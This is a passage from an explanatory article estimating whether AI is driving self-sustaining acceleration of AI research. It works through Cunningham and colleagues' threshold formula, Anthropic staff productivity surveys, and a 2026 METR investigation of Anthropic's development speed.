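Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate this. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that speeds up even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stop growing. This is a stricter standard than $r > 1$ in the example above, because they require the percentage growth rate to rise, and not just the size of each gain. In simplified form, their condition is

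$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor, the return on research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both efficiency and effort seem to triple every year, so this factor is about 1. The last factor, about 6.5, measures how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the middle factor, how much a more capable model adds to research effort, therefore has to exceed $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$.

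Capability here means the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a scale that doesn't end at 100. Each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure from a poll in which Anthropic's research staff reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The index has risen 16 points since early 2025, so a fourfold rise in output works out to $4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$ per point. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

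The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Their paper also lists an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. By this reference's own arithmetic, that estimate gives a return on research of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to roughly 7%, which is below the 9%. But the fourfold productivity gain is probably too high. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold over six months, which suggests that research effort is growing faster than assumed. That would raise the threshold. The calculation is most useful for identifying what to measure.

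### A newer measurement

On 5 November 2026, METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (this reference's calculation).

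METR's assessment is the strongest evidence yet that AI speeds up AI development, and it comes from outside the company. It is newer than the July system card and covers unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR found no significant bottlenecks and expects fully autonomous contributions to play a larger role soon, although people still control the process.

METR's findings don't yet establish self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition requires progress to accelerate without growth in training compute. METR ruled out that compute growth had sped up, but not that compute was still growing. The two rates of progress, one before October 2025 and one after, are also consistent with a single increase to a faster but steady pace. However, METR found that AI's contribution grew over the period, which makes a single increase less likely.

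Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a real doubling of research effort would pass the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 index points higher (this reference's calculation). But research effort depends on computing power for experiments as well as on people's productivity. METR had also warned, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like these. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomized trial that measures how much extra productivity a more capable model brings.
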